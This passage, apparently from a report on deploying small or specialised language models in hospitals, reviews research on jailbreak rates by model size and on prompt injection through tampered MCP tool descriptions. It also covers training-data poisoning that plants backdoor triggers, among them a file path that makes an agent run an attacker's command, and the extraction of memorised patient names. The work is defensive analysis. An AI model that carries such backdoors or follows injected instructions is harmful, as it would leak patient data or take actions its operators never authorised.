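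Training explained more of the difference in resistance to attack than size did. Three of the models that Wang and colleagues tested have 1.5 billion parameters and learned from the answers of DeepSeek's reasoning models. Attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time against the standard version, but only 6.7% and 1.6% against two versions whose training examples included reasoning about safety. Training can also make a model less safe. MiniCPM-2B answered 18.6% of plain harmful requests when it had learned only from example answers, and 45.7% when it had an extra stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this extra stage can reward helpfulness without including enough examples of refusal.

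Most of these comparisons are between finished models, whose developers may not have disclosed every difference. The 59 models also have at most 5 billion parameters, so the weak correlation can't show what happens at 70 billion. Wang and colleagues tested two larger models for comparison. The 12-billion-parameter StableLM answered 18.6% of plain harmful requests, while two 1.6-billion-parameter versions answered 61.4% and 75.7%. But across all the attacks, Qwen3 did no better with 14 billion parameters (40.6%) than with 4 billion (40.5%).

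### A wider range of sizes

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found a much stronger effect of size. Pal gave 12 models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. These are the results for eight of them:

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
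| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |

Testing with plain requests ranks the models in nearly the same order as testing with jailbreaks, but it makes every model look much safer than it is. The jailbreaks multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 6 to 18. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the odds rose about eightfold, from 0.018 to 0.144.

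Some of the gap between small and large models may have causes other than size. Pal ran compressed versions of the small models on a free cloud machine and reached the large ones through online services, which may add their own filters. Compression probably doesn't explain the gap, since Wang and colleagues found that it made models slightly more resistant. The program that judged the answers also agreed less well with a human reviewer on the weakest models, which often gave confused replies. But even if every confused reply had been wrongly counted as a success, attacks would still have succeeded about 40% of the time against the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini, compared with about 16% against the large ones.

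A hospital shouldn't choose a model by its parameter count. Phi-3.5-mini has less than a tenth as many parameters as Mixtral but resisted far more jailbreaks. Mixtral was the oldest model in the comparison, so weaker safety training may explain its result. Larger models aren't always harder to attack within a family either. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series had 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively, and both smaller and larger versions did better.

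*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to resist attacks better (a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success), but the trend was not significant (p = 0.12). The lack of significance is weak evidence against an effect of size, because with seven models the correlation would have to reach about −0.79 to be significant. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral-7B and 17.2% against Llama-3-8B, although the two models are nearly the same size.

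That study's scores also call for caution, because Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked their main judge, a language model, against human labels. It scored 18.4% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B as successful, while a simpler judge that looked for refusal phrases scored 40.8% as successful. Much of the difference arose because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so the simpler judge counted at least 49 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

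How easily a model can be attacked also depends on the attacker's model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a hospital keeps the same small model for years while attackers get better ones, its model will probably become easier to attack.

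### Training models to resist attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the attacks to its training data with the correct responses, and repeat. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, a revision of work first released in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested how model size affects this process. They mostly used models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one classification task, such as recognising spam. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a text the model had classified correctly before.

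Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When the task was judging film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when the task was detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, and found that the larger ones were steadily more resistant, as in Pal's study. They suggest that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

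On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more computing overall because each example takes more to process. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker's text appeared slightly earlier in the input than it had in training. No model reliably resisted attacks when that text came at the beginning.

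Small models can still benefit a great deal from adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used it on three of their weakest models, and it lowered the average attack success rate from 58% to 10%. But it gave almost no protection against attacks spread over several messages, which were unlike the attacks used in training.

At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, the attacker gained an advantage when both sides doubled their computing. This advantage shrank as models grew, and extrapolating the trend suggests that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with very large models. The results also apply to monitors, many of which are small classifiers. A hospital that uses a small monitor to protect its letter-writing model has to consider attacks on the monitor too.

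### What the attacker gains

Many tests count an attack as successful when the model complies, even if its answer is useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) measured a model's willingness to answer separately from its ability to give a useful answer, and found that most automatic scoring methods gave too much credit to willing but useless answers. This matters especially for small models, because Wang and colleagues found that many of the weaker small models mostly repeated themselves when they complied. One TinyLlama model, asked how to injure people, repeated generic phrases without any practical detail.

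A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. But more capable models seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The loss shrank as capability rose, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Developers therefore can't rely on a jailbreak to degrade a very capable model's answers.

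A small model's limited knowledge protects against someone who wants expert help with a weapon. It protects a hospital much less, because attackers there are more likely to want a patient's record or a false letter. Copying a record into a reply takes little skill, and a model that can write a discharge letter can also write a false one. The harm then depends mainly on what the surrounding software lets the model read and send. If the model runs offline, no outside provider is watching for misuse either.

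### Agents with tools

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks, such as looking up share holdings or managing a software project, each with one attack built in. For example, a tampered tool description could make the agent look up the wrong company.

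| Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 42.0% |

Across all 13 models, those that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (r = −0.572, p = 0.041). Zong and colleagues suggest that developers have trained the better agents to follow tool instructions precisely, so they also follow malicious ones. This fits the jailbreak results, in which more capable small models were easier to mislead with elaborate prompts.

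The correlation is fragile, however. Without Qwen3-235B it weakens to about −0.49 and is no longer significant, and GPT-4o did badly on both measures. Gray Swan AI found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance in a large public competition to attack agents, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

Neither result shows that small agents are safer. When Zong and colleagues compared models by the tasks they completed, the most resistant one had 235 billion parameters. The retest of Jatmo, which used models fine-tuned on a single task, also found no consistent effect of size on prompt injection. All the models in the table are now old, and even the best completed only about a fifth of the tasks while under attack. An agent that resists attacks mainly because it can't do the work would be of little use to a hospital.

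### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, by planting harmful examples in its training data. This is called data poisoning, and it is often used to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

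Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption can be wrong. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250.

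The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Each model's standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

smallest model: 420,000 ÷ (20 × 600 million) = 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

largest model: 420,000 ÷ (20 × 13 billion) = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for a given number of poisoned examples.

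A small model trained on a small, curated dataset is therefore not safe just because it is small. If 250 documents can poison a model trained on billions of tokens, a similar number might poison one trained on 10,000 discharge letters. However, people can control who adds to a small dataset and inspect what it contains. If 250 of the 10,000 letters were poisoned, they would make up 2.5% of the set, and a random sample of 100 letters would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. A random sample of 100 documents from the largest model's training data would almost certainly include none.

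Reviewing the letters helps only if the reviewer can recognise a poisoned one, and the most effective poison may look ordinary. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that documents stating a false rule in normal prose worked better as poison than conversations demonstrating the bad behaviour. Adding more clean letters is not a reliable fix either, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect in small open models.

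If the hospital fine-tunes an existing model, it also inherits any poison from the developer's training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with agents trained to run commands on a computer, poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data and keeping the later training clean. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the agent with 0.6 billion parameters issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% with 4 billion.

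That favours smaller models, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend. The poison made models prefer one named person or thing over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviour and trained their models differently, so neither settles how size affects whether a backdoor survives. A letter-writing model that cannot run commands could not carry out the attack that Hu and colleagues planted, but a backdoor could still make it leave out an allergy whenever a certain phrase appeared in the notes.

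## Do small or specialised models protect personal data better?

Small and specialised models do not generally protect personal data better than large ones. A small model can store less than a large one, but it still has more than enough capacity to store a hospital's letters. Fine-tuning it on those letters creates a risk of disclosing their contents that the original model did not pose. Running a model of any size on the hospital's own machines keeps records away from a supplier, but the hospital then has to detect misuse itself.

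A model can expose personal data in three main ways. It can repeat something from its training data, such as a former patient's name. It can infer a fact that nobody stated, such as an illness from a list of drugs. And whoever runs the model can see and keep what users send it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. They argue that other privacy harms are more pressing.

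### How much can a model store?

Memorisation is hard to measure because a model can produce a text it never stored. A model that has learned arithmetic can give the right answer to a sum in its training data without remembering it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates generalisation, which is what a model has learned about language as a whole, from unintended memorisation, which is what it retains about particular training texts.

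They measure both in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to write that text down with the model's help. A text to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The measure compares the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge:

unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

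Suppose the reference model assigns a sentence about a patient a probability of one in a million (about 20 bits), and the hospital's model assigns it one in a thousand (about 10 bits). The hospital's model has then memorised about 10 bits of the sentence.

Morris and colleagues looked for the limit by training models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens held 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1 million parameters can hold about 5,100 sequences. Doubling the storage for each parameter raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with billions is an extrapolation.

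Models trained on ordinary text also retained information until their capacity was full. With more data after that, they retained less about each text and relied more on general patterns.

### Can an attacker tell who was in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A successful attack can reveal private information. If the data came from a cancer clinic, for example, anyone whose record was in it was probably a patient there.

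In the simplest attack, the attacker measures how well the model predicts a record and guesses that well-predicted records were in the training data. The attack gets harder as the training data outgrow the model's capacity, because the model then retains so little about each record that it predicts training records about as well as new ones. Morris and colleagues tested this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using passages of 64 tokens. The F1 score in the table combines the attack's recall with the share of its positive guesses that are right. Random guessing gives about 0.5.

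| Passages in the training data | Tokens per parameter | F1 score of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 7.0 | 0.55 |

Current models train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, so this attack should fail on an average passage from their pre-training data. *Win-k* (2025) found that membership inference works on small models but becomes less effective as they get smaller, which fits their lower capacity.

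Software that lets a model search a private database can also reveal whether a particular document is in it. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested an attack that blanks out words in a document and asks the system to fill them in, which is much easier if the system can look the document up. The attack's AUROC was about 0.99 in most settings, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. The system at Groningen is protected by its narrow scope rather than its model's size, because the software attaches documents from one patient's record and so gives a user no wider database to probe.

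### A large training set and a small one

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity per token is:

8 billion × 3.6 ÷ 15 trillion = 0.002 bits

Now suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model with 1 billion parameters on 15 million tokens of patient letters, or 30,000 letters of 500 tokens each. If each token carries 3 bits that the model could not have predicted, which is only an assumption, storing every letter would take this share of its capacity:

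(15 million × 3) ÷ (1 billion × 3.6) = 45 million ÷ 3.6 billion = about 1%

The hospital's model has an eighth as many parameters as the larger one but was trained on a millionth as much text, so it could in principle retain every letter. The larger model can't, on average, retain its training data.

A model with the capacity to memorise personal data does not necessarily memorise it. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and real medical cases. They added a made-up patient identifier to each medical case, then gave the model only the identifier and measured how strongly it favoured that patient's diagnosis. Models memorised more when the dataset was smaller, when each training step changed the weights more, and when training continued after the model had stopped improving on new text.

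Stopping training at that point removed much of the memorisation, and among models stopped there, size had no consistent effect. Larger models memorised more when training went on too long. A hospital that trains a small model carelessly could therefore end up with a model that leaks more personal data than a larger one trained with care.

Many organisations fine-tune only a small set of added parameters and leave the rest unchanged, which seems to limit what a model can store. In a study of German clinical records, one such set had 5.6 million parameters. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter applies to them, they can hold about 20 million bits, less than half of what the letters in the example need. But an attacker doesn't need whole letters. If a name takes 30 bits, 20 million bits could hold more than 600,000 names. In the German study, training eight times as many parameters did not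 increase the total number of names the researchers extracted, although the number of different names rose from 17 to 23.

### Rare and repeated details

Models don't spread their capacity evenly across their training data, so an average of 0.002 bits per token doesn't rule out heavy memorisation of particular passages. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could store, and the passages it memorised most were typically those with the rarest words. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

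Both model size and repetition in the training data affect how much personal data a model reproduces. Makhlouf and colleagues gave older models blank email headers and checked the addresses they wrote against a large set of real company emails in their training data. In the Pythia family, whose members differ only in size, 5,000 prompts produced 1 real address from the model with 70 million parameters, 88 from the one with 410 million and 263 from the one with 1.4 billion. Across all their tests, they recovered 0.2% of the addresses that appeared once in the training data, but 26.9% of those that appeared at least 50 times.

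The check against the training data was important because models generate many plausible but fake addresses. In one set of tests, a model generated an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, and only 27 were real addresses from the emails.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) had more control because they planted biographies and other texts in the training data themselves. Their 8-billion-parameter model memorised the planted texts after fewer repeats than their 1-billion-parameter model. Increasing the rest of the training data from 100 to 500 billion tokens weakened memorisation of texts repeated the same number of times. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 repeats of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of it to identify a missing detail almost every time.

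Timing also made a difference. Models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout. Fine-tuning comes after all of this, so a hospital that fine-tunes on patient letters may be putting its most sensitive data in the worst place. (Wei and colleagues varied the timing only within pre-training, so this is an inference.)

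If two models have the same pre-training data, the smaller one will probably reveal less of it. That helps people whose details were on the web, but we can infer little from it about patients whose letters the hospital adds later. Patients with unusual conditions may be most exposed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed 20 examples containing random numbers into 2,000 ordinary ones. The model memorised the numbers almost perfectly, even though its average performance on new examples looked good. Training continued for as long as performance on the ordinary examples kept improving, and each extra pass gave the model another chance to memorise the numbers.

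### Models trained on German clinical records

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models on 26,306 real discharge summaries from a university hospital in Munich to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the input but not in the plans the models learned to write, so the task did not require memorising them.

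To test for leaks, Szep and colleagues gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a summary and checked whether it continued with the right name. They repeated this with the first letter of the name as a hint. The table counts correct names, including repeats of the same one:

| Model | Parameters | No hint: before → after fine-tuning | With first letter: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
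| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 |

With the hint, fine-tuning increased the count in all four models with up to 3 billion parameters and reduced it in the three larger ones. Even so, the evidence that small models leak more is weak.

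The original models had almost certainly never seen these private records, yet the largest completed 90 names. They must have been guessing, and larger models seem to guess better, perhaps because they have learned more about common German names. A correct name after fine-tuning may also be a guess, so the counts don't measure leakage directly. A fall in the count doesn't prove that nothing leaked either, because the plans used for training had placeholders instead of names, and the fine-tuned model wrote placeholders more often, which can hide a name it has stored.

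The figure of 91 is also unusual. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model four more times with different random starting points and got 36, 29, 36 and 36, all slightly above the original model's 25. The 91 correct completions involved only 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning.

A looser test, which counted any name from the whole dataset, gave a different pattern. Without the hint, the count rose in five of the seven models, including those with 8 and 12 billion parameters. But even more guesses count as matches in this test. When a prompt told the models to recover lost data, the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama wrote 17,725 different names from the dataset, and the original wrote 17,282.

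Repeated names were not much easier to extract in this study. A name's frequency in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced that name (R² = 0.24). Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when each training step was about ten times as large. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

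Smaller models can also leak personal data. Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, planted invented patients and their conditions in the training data of a medical chatbot with 347 million parameters. Simple questions recovered at most 0.22% of the conditions, but a stronger method recovered up to 9.07% when the planted facts used a fixed sentence, and up to 4.53% when the wording varied. Some of these matches may again be guesses, because conditions such as joint pain were common in the data. Still, the gap between the methods shows that a hospital can't rely on a few simple questions to test for leaks.

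### Do the remedies work?

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence training and adds random noise to hide what influence remains. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, which for a single letter is:

chance of a given result with the letter ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Szep and colleagues set ε to 6 and δ to 0.00001 in their main tests on discharge summaries. Since e⁶ is about 403, the guarantee still allows one letter to make a result hundreds of times more likely. The guarantee also covers each record rather than each person, so a patient named in ten letters gets much weaker protection.

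They also tried two methods that work after fine-tuning. Unlearning trains the model to give less probability to chosen names. Preference training shows it pairs of texts and rewards it for preferring the one with the names masked. These are averages over three to five runs for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, apart from the single result for the original model:

| Training | Names completed with first letter | Quality of follow-up plans |
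|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 0.701 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 0.700 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 0.721 |

The quality score measures how similar a plan is in meaning to the real one. Szep and colleagues stress that even the best method reduced extraction by only about 40%. That may be too pessimistic, because the original model reached a count of 25 by guessing, and all three remedies came close to that. Results from ordinary fine-tuning also varied so much between runs that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

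The remedies did not work equally well at every size. The original model with 8 billion parameters completed 83 names. In single runs, it completed 48 after ordinary fine-tuning, 50 after differential privacy, 51 after unlearning and 3 after preference training. Because 3 is far below what guessing achieves, the result suggests that preference training taught the model to withhold names rather than erasing them. Someone with the weights might be able to undo this with more fine-tuning, as with other safeguards.

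Studies also disagree about how much differential privacy reduces the improvement from fine-tuning. In the table, it removed about 9% of the improvement. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it removed most of the improvement before memorisation fell to the level of an untrained model. The difference may be due to their stricter standard, which judged each model by its worst result on four measures of memorisation.

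Their own method trains a second model on the other half of the data. Training penalises the main model whenever it gives a token much more probability than the second model does. A diagnosis that follows from the symptoms is likely under both models, so it incurs no penalty, but a patient's phone number does. This brought memorisation close to the untrained level with little loss of quality. However, the method offers no guarantee, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

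The hospital could avoid the problem by not training on patient letters. Groningen limits a general-purpose model with a prompt and software, so no letters enter the weights unless a supplier trains on what Groningen sends. Narrowing a model with software can therefore protect past patients better than narrowing it by fine-tuning.

### Inferring what nobody wrote

A model can also work out private facts from the text it is given. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a post that mentions an "Industrial Area", the price of a karak tea, and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. From this, a reader or a model can guess that the writer lives in Qatar and is about 30.

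Researchers tested ten models on 525 invented conversations, asking for details such as age, location and occupation. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%. The models averaged 86.8% for gender but only 38.9% for age, where a guess within five years counted as correct.

Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones from the same family, but there was no consistent trend across families. Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters did better than Qwen3 with 14 billion, and Llama 2 with 13 billion did worse than several smaller models. Training data may explain part of this, since the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens and the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion. Gemma 4 also graded many of the answers, including its own, which could have raised its score.

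All ten models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the comparison can't show whether a model with 1 billion would infer less. The answer may not matter much to the hospital, because using a weak model to write letters doesn't protect patients from someone who obtains a letter and gives it to a stronger model. The hospital's own model matters mainly when it writes an inference into a letter, for example by naming an infection that the notes only imply through a prescription. A fixed set of fields makes this less likely, and a monitor can check each statement against the notes.

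Removing background information before sending a question to a model provider protects personal data only partly. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that keeps the user's profile on their own device, where a smaller model adapts an answer drafted by a large model elsewhere. The large model's provider could infer every personal attribute tested when it received the whole profile, and could still infer 55% of them when it received only the question.

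### What does local hosting protect?

A supplier that runs a model receives whatever users send, and may keep it for a long time. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in September 2025 Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations unless the consumer opted out, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out. Giving an answer a thumbs up or down could lead to storage for ten years. A court had also ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' chats, including deleted ones. These policies may have changed since, and large organisations could get better terms, including agreements that the supplier would keep nothing. A hospital should therefore check its own contract rather than rely on the rules for consumers.

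If the hospital runs the model itself, the supplier never receives the records, so it can't train on them, lose them in a breach or hand them to a court. Small models make this cheaper, but a large model protects records from the supplier just as well if the hospital can afford the hardware. Yuksel's hospital, for example, runs a 235-billion-parameter model itself.

Local hosting does not stop the model from repeating its training data or an employee from looking up a neighbour. If a small model runs on a ward laptop, a thief who takes the laptop also gets the weights. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on patient letters, the thief can try to extract names for as long as they like without being monitored.

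Running a model locally also removes a layer of protection. A supplier that hosts a model can see suspicious requests, compare them across customers and suspend an account. It may recognise an attack on one hospital because it has already seen the same attack on another. Once the model runs on the hospital's own machines, the supplier no longer sees the requests, and the hospital has to monitor them itself. This monitoring matters more because many small models are easy to jailbreak.

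But local hosting also lets the hospital read the model's activations and attach its own probe. Misuse may therefore be easier or harder to detect, depending on whether the hospital has the staff and skill to replace the supplier's monitoring. The hospital should keep the logs out of reach of the people who run the model, since they may be the ones misusing it.

### Monitoring needs records

Monitoring can itself threaten privacy. A monitor has to read a letter to check it, and staff usually need a copy to investigate an alarm, trace a fault or measure how many errors the monitor missed. Each copy is another place the letter can leak from. If the hospital fine-tunes a monitor on real letters, the monitor may memorise them too.

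False alarms make this worse. Mireshghallah and Li report that in 2025 Anthropic kept flagged consumer conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. Because harmful conversations are rare, most of those kept may be harmless. In the earlier example, only about one flagged conversation in twelve was harmful. A less accurate monitor would intrude on many more people to catch the same number of harmful conversations.

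The hospital could keep only totals, which would reveal a common fault such as missing follow-up plans. But totals don't show which patients need a corrected letter, or whether the model ignored a document or never received it. They can also identify people when the groups are small. For example, a report of one letter about HIV from a ward with four patients could help anyone who works there identify the patient. Hiding all counts below ten would prevent this, but it would also hide the rare errors the hospital most needs to find.

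Another option is to keep the letters but remove names, dates and other identifiers. If each letter contains 20 identifiers and a program finds 99% of them, with independent misses, it would remove all 20 from about 82% of letters (0.99²⁰). Almost one letter in five would still contain at least one. Even a perfectly redacted letter describes the patient's age, illness and treatment, from which a person or a model might work out who the patient is.

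Redaction can also remove the evidence of an error. If the model copies one patient's allergy into another's letter, the names may be the only sign of the mistake. Replacing each name with its own code everywhere it appears would keep the mismatch visible. The hospital would have to store the key to the codes separately and limit who can use it.

A hospital can avoid some copying because its record system already holds the notes and the final letter. The monitor's log could contain only the time, the model version, a score and a reference to the patient's record, which staff would open only to investigate an alarm. But the record system may not keep the model's draft, and without it nobody can tell whether the model or the doctor left out the allergy. The hospital could store each draft for a few weeks, and longer only if someone confirms a problem.

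The hospital can't re-examine anything it has deleted. If it learns in June of an attack that began in March, the totals and scores it kept may not show which letters were affected. An agreement that a supplier will keep nothing has the same drawback. The hospital can partly make up for this by running invented patient records through the system at any time. This tests whether the attack works and whether the monitor catches it, without exposing real patients' data, but it can't show which real patients received a wrong letter.

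## Are narrow systems easier to test and hold to account?

A narrow system is easier to test and hold to account when its output is clearly right or wrong, such as an entry on a form. A system that writes free text loses much of this advantage, even if it does only one job. Software can give a general-purpose model much of the same advantage by restricting it to filling in the form. Narrow systems are not always more accurate, however, and several joined together can fail in ways that none would alone.

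### What a fixed task makes measurable

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue for narrow tools in policing. One example is a program that judges whether two photographs show the same person. Its developers have to define a right answer before training it, so they can also calculate how often it is wrong and compare its error rates for different ethnic groups. They can change one input at a time to see what affects the result. Because the program produces only a match score, its contribution is easy to distinguish from the officer's decision.

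Free text makes all of this harder. A summary of a witness statement can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true, and people may disagree about whether it does. The wording can be biased, for example if a model describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". A model can also justify a conclusion persuasively without revealing how it reached it. An officer who checks a long analysis properly has to redo much of it, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

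Breaking down an error rate by patient group can reveal a problem that the overall rate doesn't show. Suppose the hospital uses a model to copy drug allergies from 1,000 referral letters onto a form, and 50 entries are wrong, an error rate of 5%. If 100 of the letters concern patients who needed an interpreter and 14 of those entries are wrong, the rate is 14% for these patients and 4% for everyone else. The hospital could make the same comparison for omissions in discharge letters, but its doctors would first have to agree on what counts as an omission.

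Relins and Birks concede that narrow systems in criminal justice have failed too, citing studies of facial analysis and of programs that predict reoffending. Even when an error can be measured, people may not measure it or act on the result. A program can also be accurate at the wrong task, such as predicting arrests when the police want to know about crimes. Still, a fixed task makes it easier for outsiders to find such faults, and what they learn about one system is more likely to apply to others that do the same job.

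A narrow task also does not make exhaustive testing possible. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, note that even ordinary software has too many paths to test them all. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. They expect small, specialised models to be more manageable because there are fewer tasks to test. But the hospital's form-filling model still reads free text, and nobody can list every letter it might receive.

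The hospital can test a random sample instead. If the system made no errors on 1,000 letters, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 0.3%, provided future letters resembled the tested ones. That assumption is reasonable for a steady stream of referrals, but much less so for a chat assistant that people can ask anything.

### Narrow model or narrow job?

Advocates of narrow systems disagree about what makes a system narrow. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, define it by how many tasks outside users can request, regardless of the model's size. By this definition, Groningen's letter-writing system is specialised even though it runs on GPT-4o. Relins and Birks would call it general-purpose, because they classify a system by its model rather than the software around it. They argue that a model's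 biases and its fluent but unreliable explanations carry over into every product built on it.

How easily errors can be measured depends more on the task than on the model. Anyone can test a general-purpose model on one fixed task, as Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) did in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave a text, a question and a form to fill in to 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and other general-purpose models, then compared each entry with the right answer. The hospital could do the same, and could also delete the sentence about an allergy to see whether the entry changes.

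Relins and Birks argue more convincingly that a supplier may update a general-purpose model for reasons unrelated to the hospital, which can make earlier tests out of date. The hospital can reduce this risk by hosting the model itself or by agreeing with the supplier to keep the version fixed. A general-purpose model also has abilities that the hospital's test doesn't cover, which could matter if an attacker gets past the software's restrictions.

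El-Mhamdi and colleagues base part of their case on how engineers build complex software, which is to divide it into modules, define what each should do, test each separately and give it only the access it needs. One such module is SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Because it does one precisely defined thing, researchers have been able to study it for decades, and much modern software relies on it. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as translation and drafting emails are extremely hard to specify. The same is true of writing a discharge letter.

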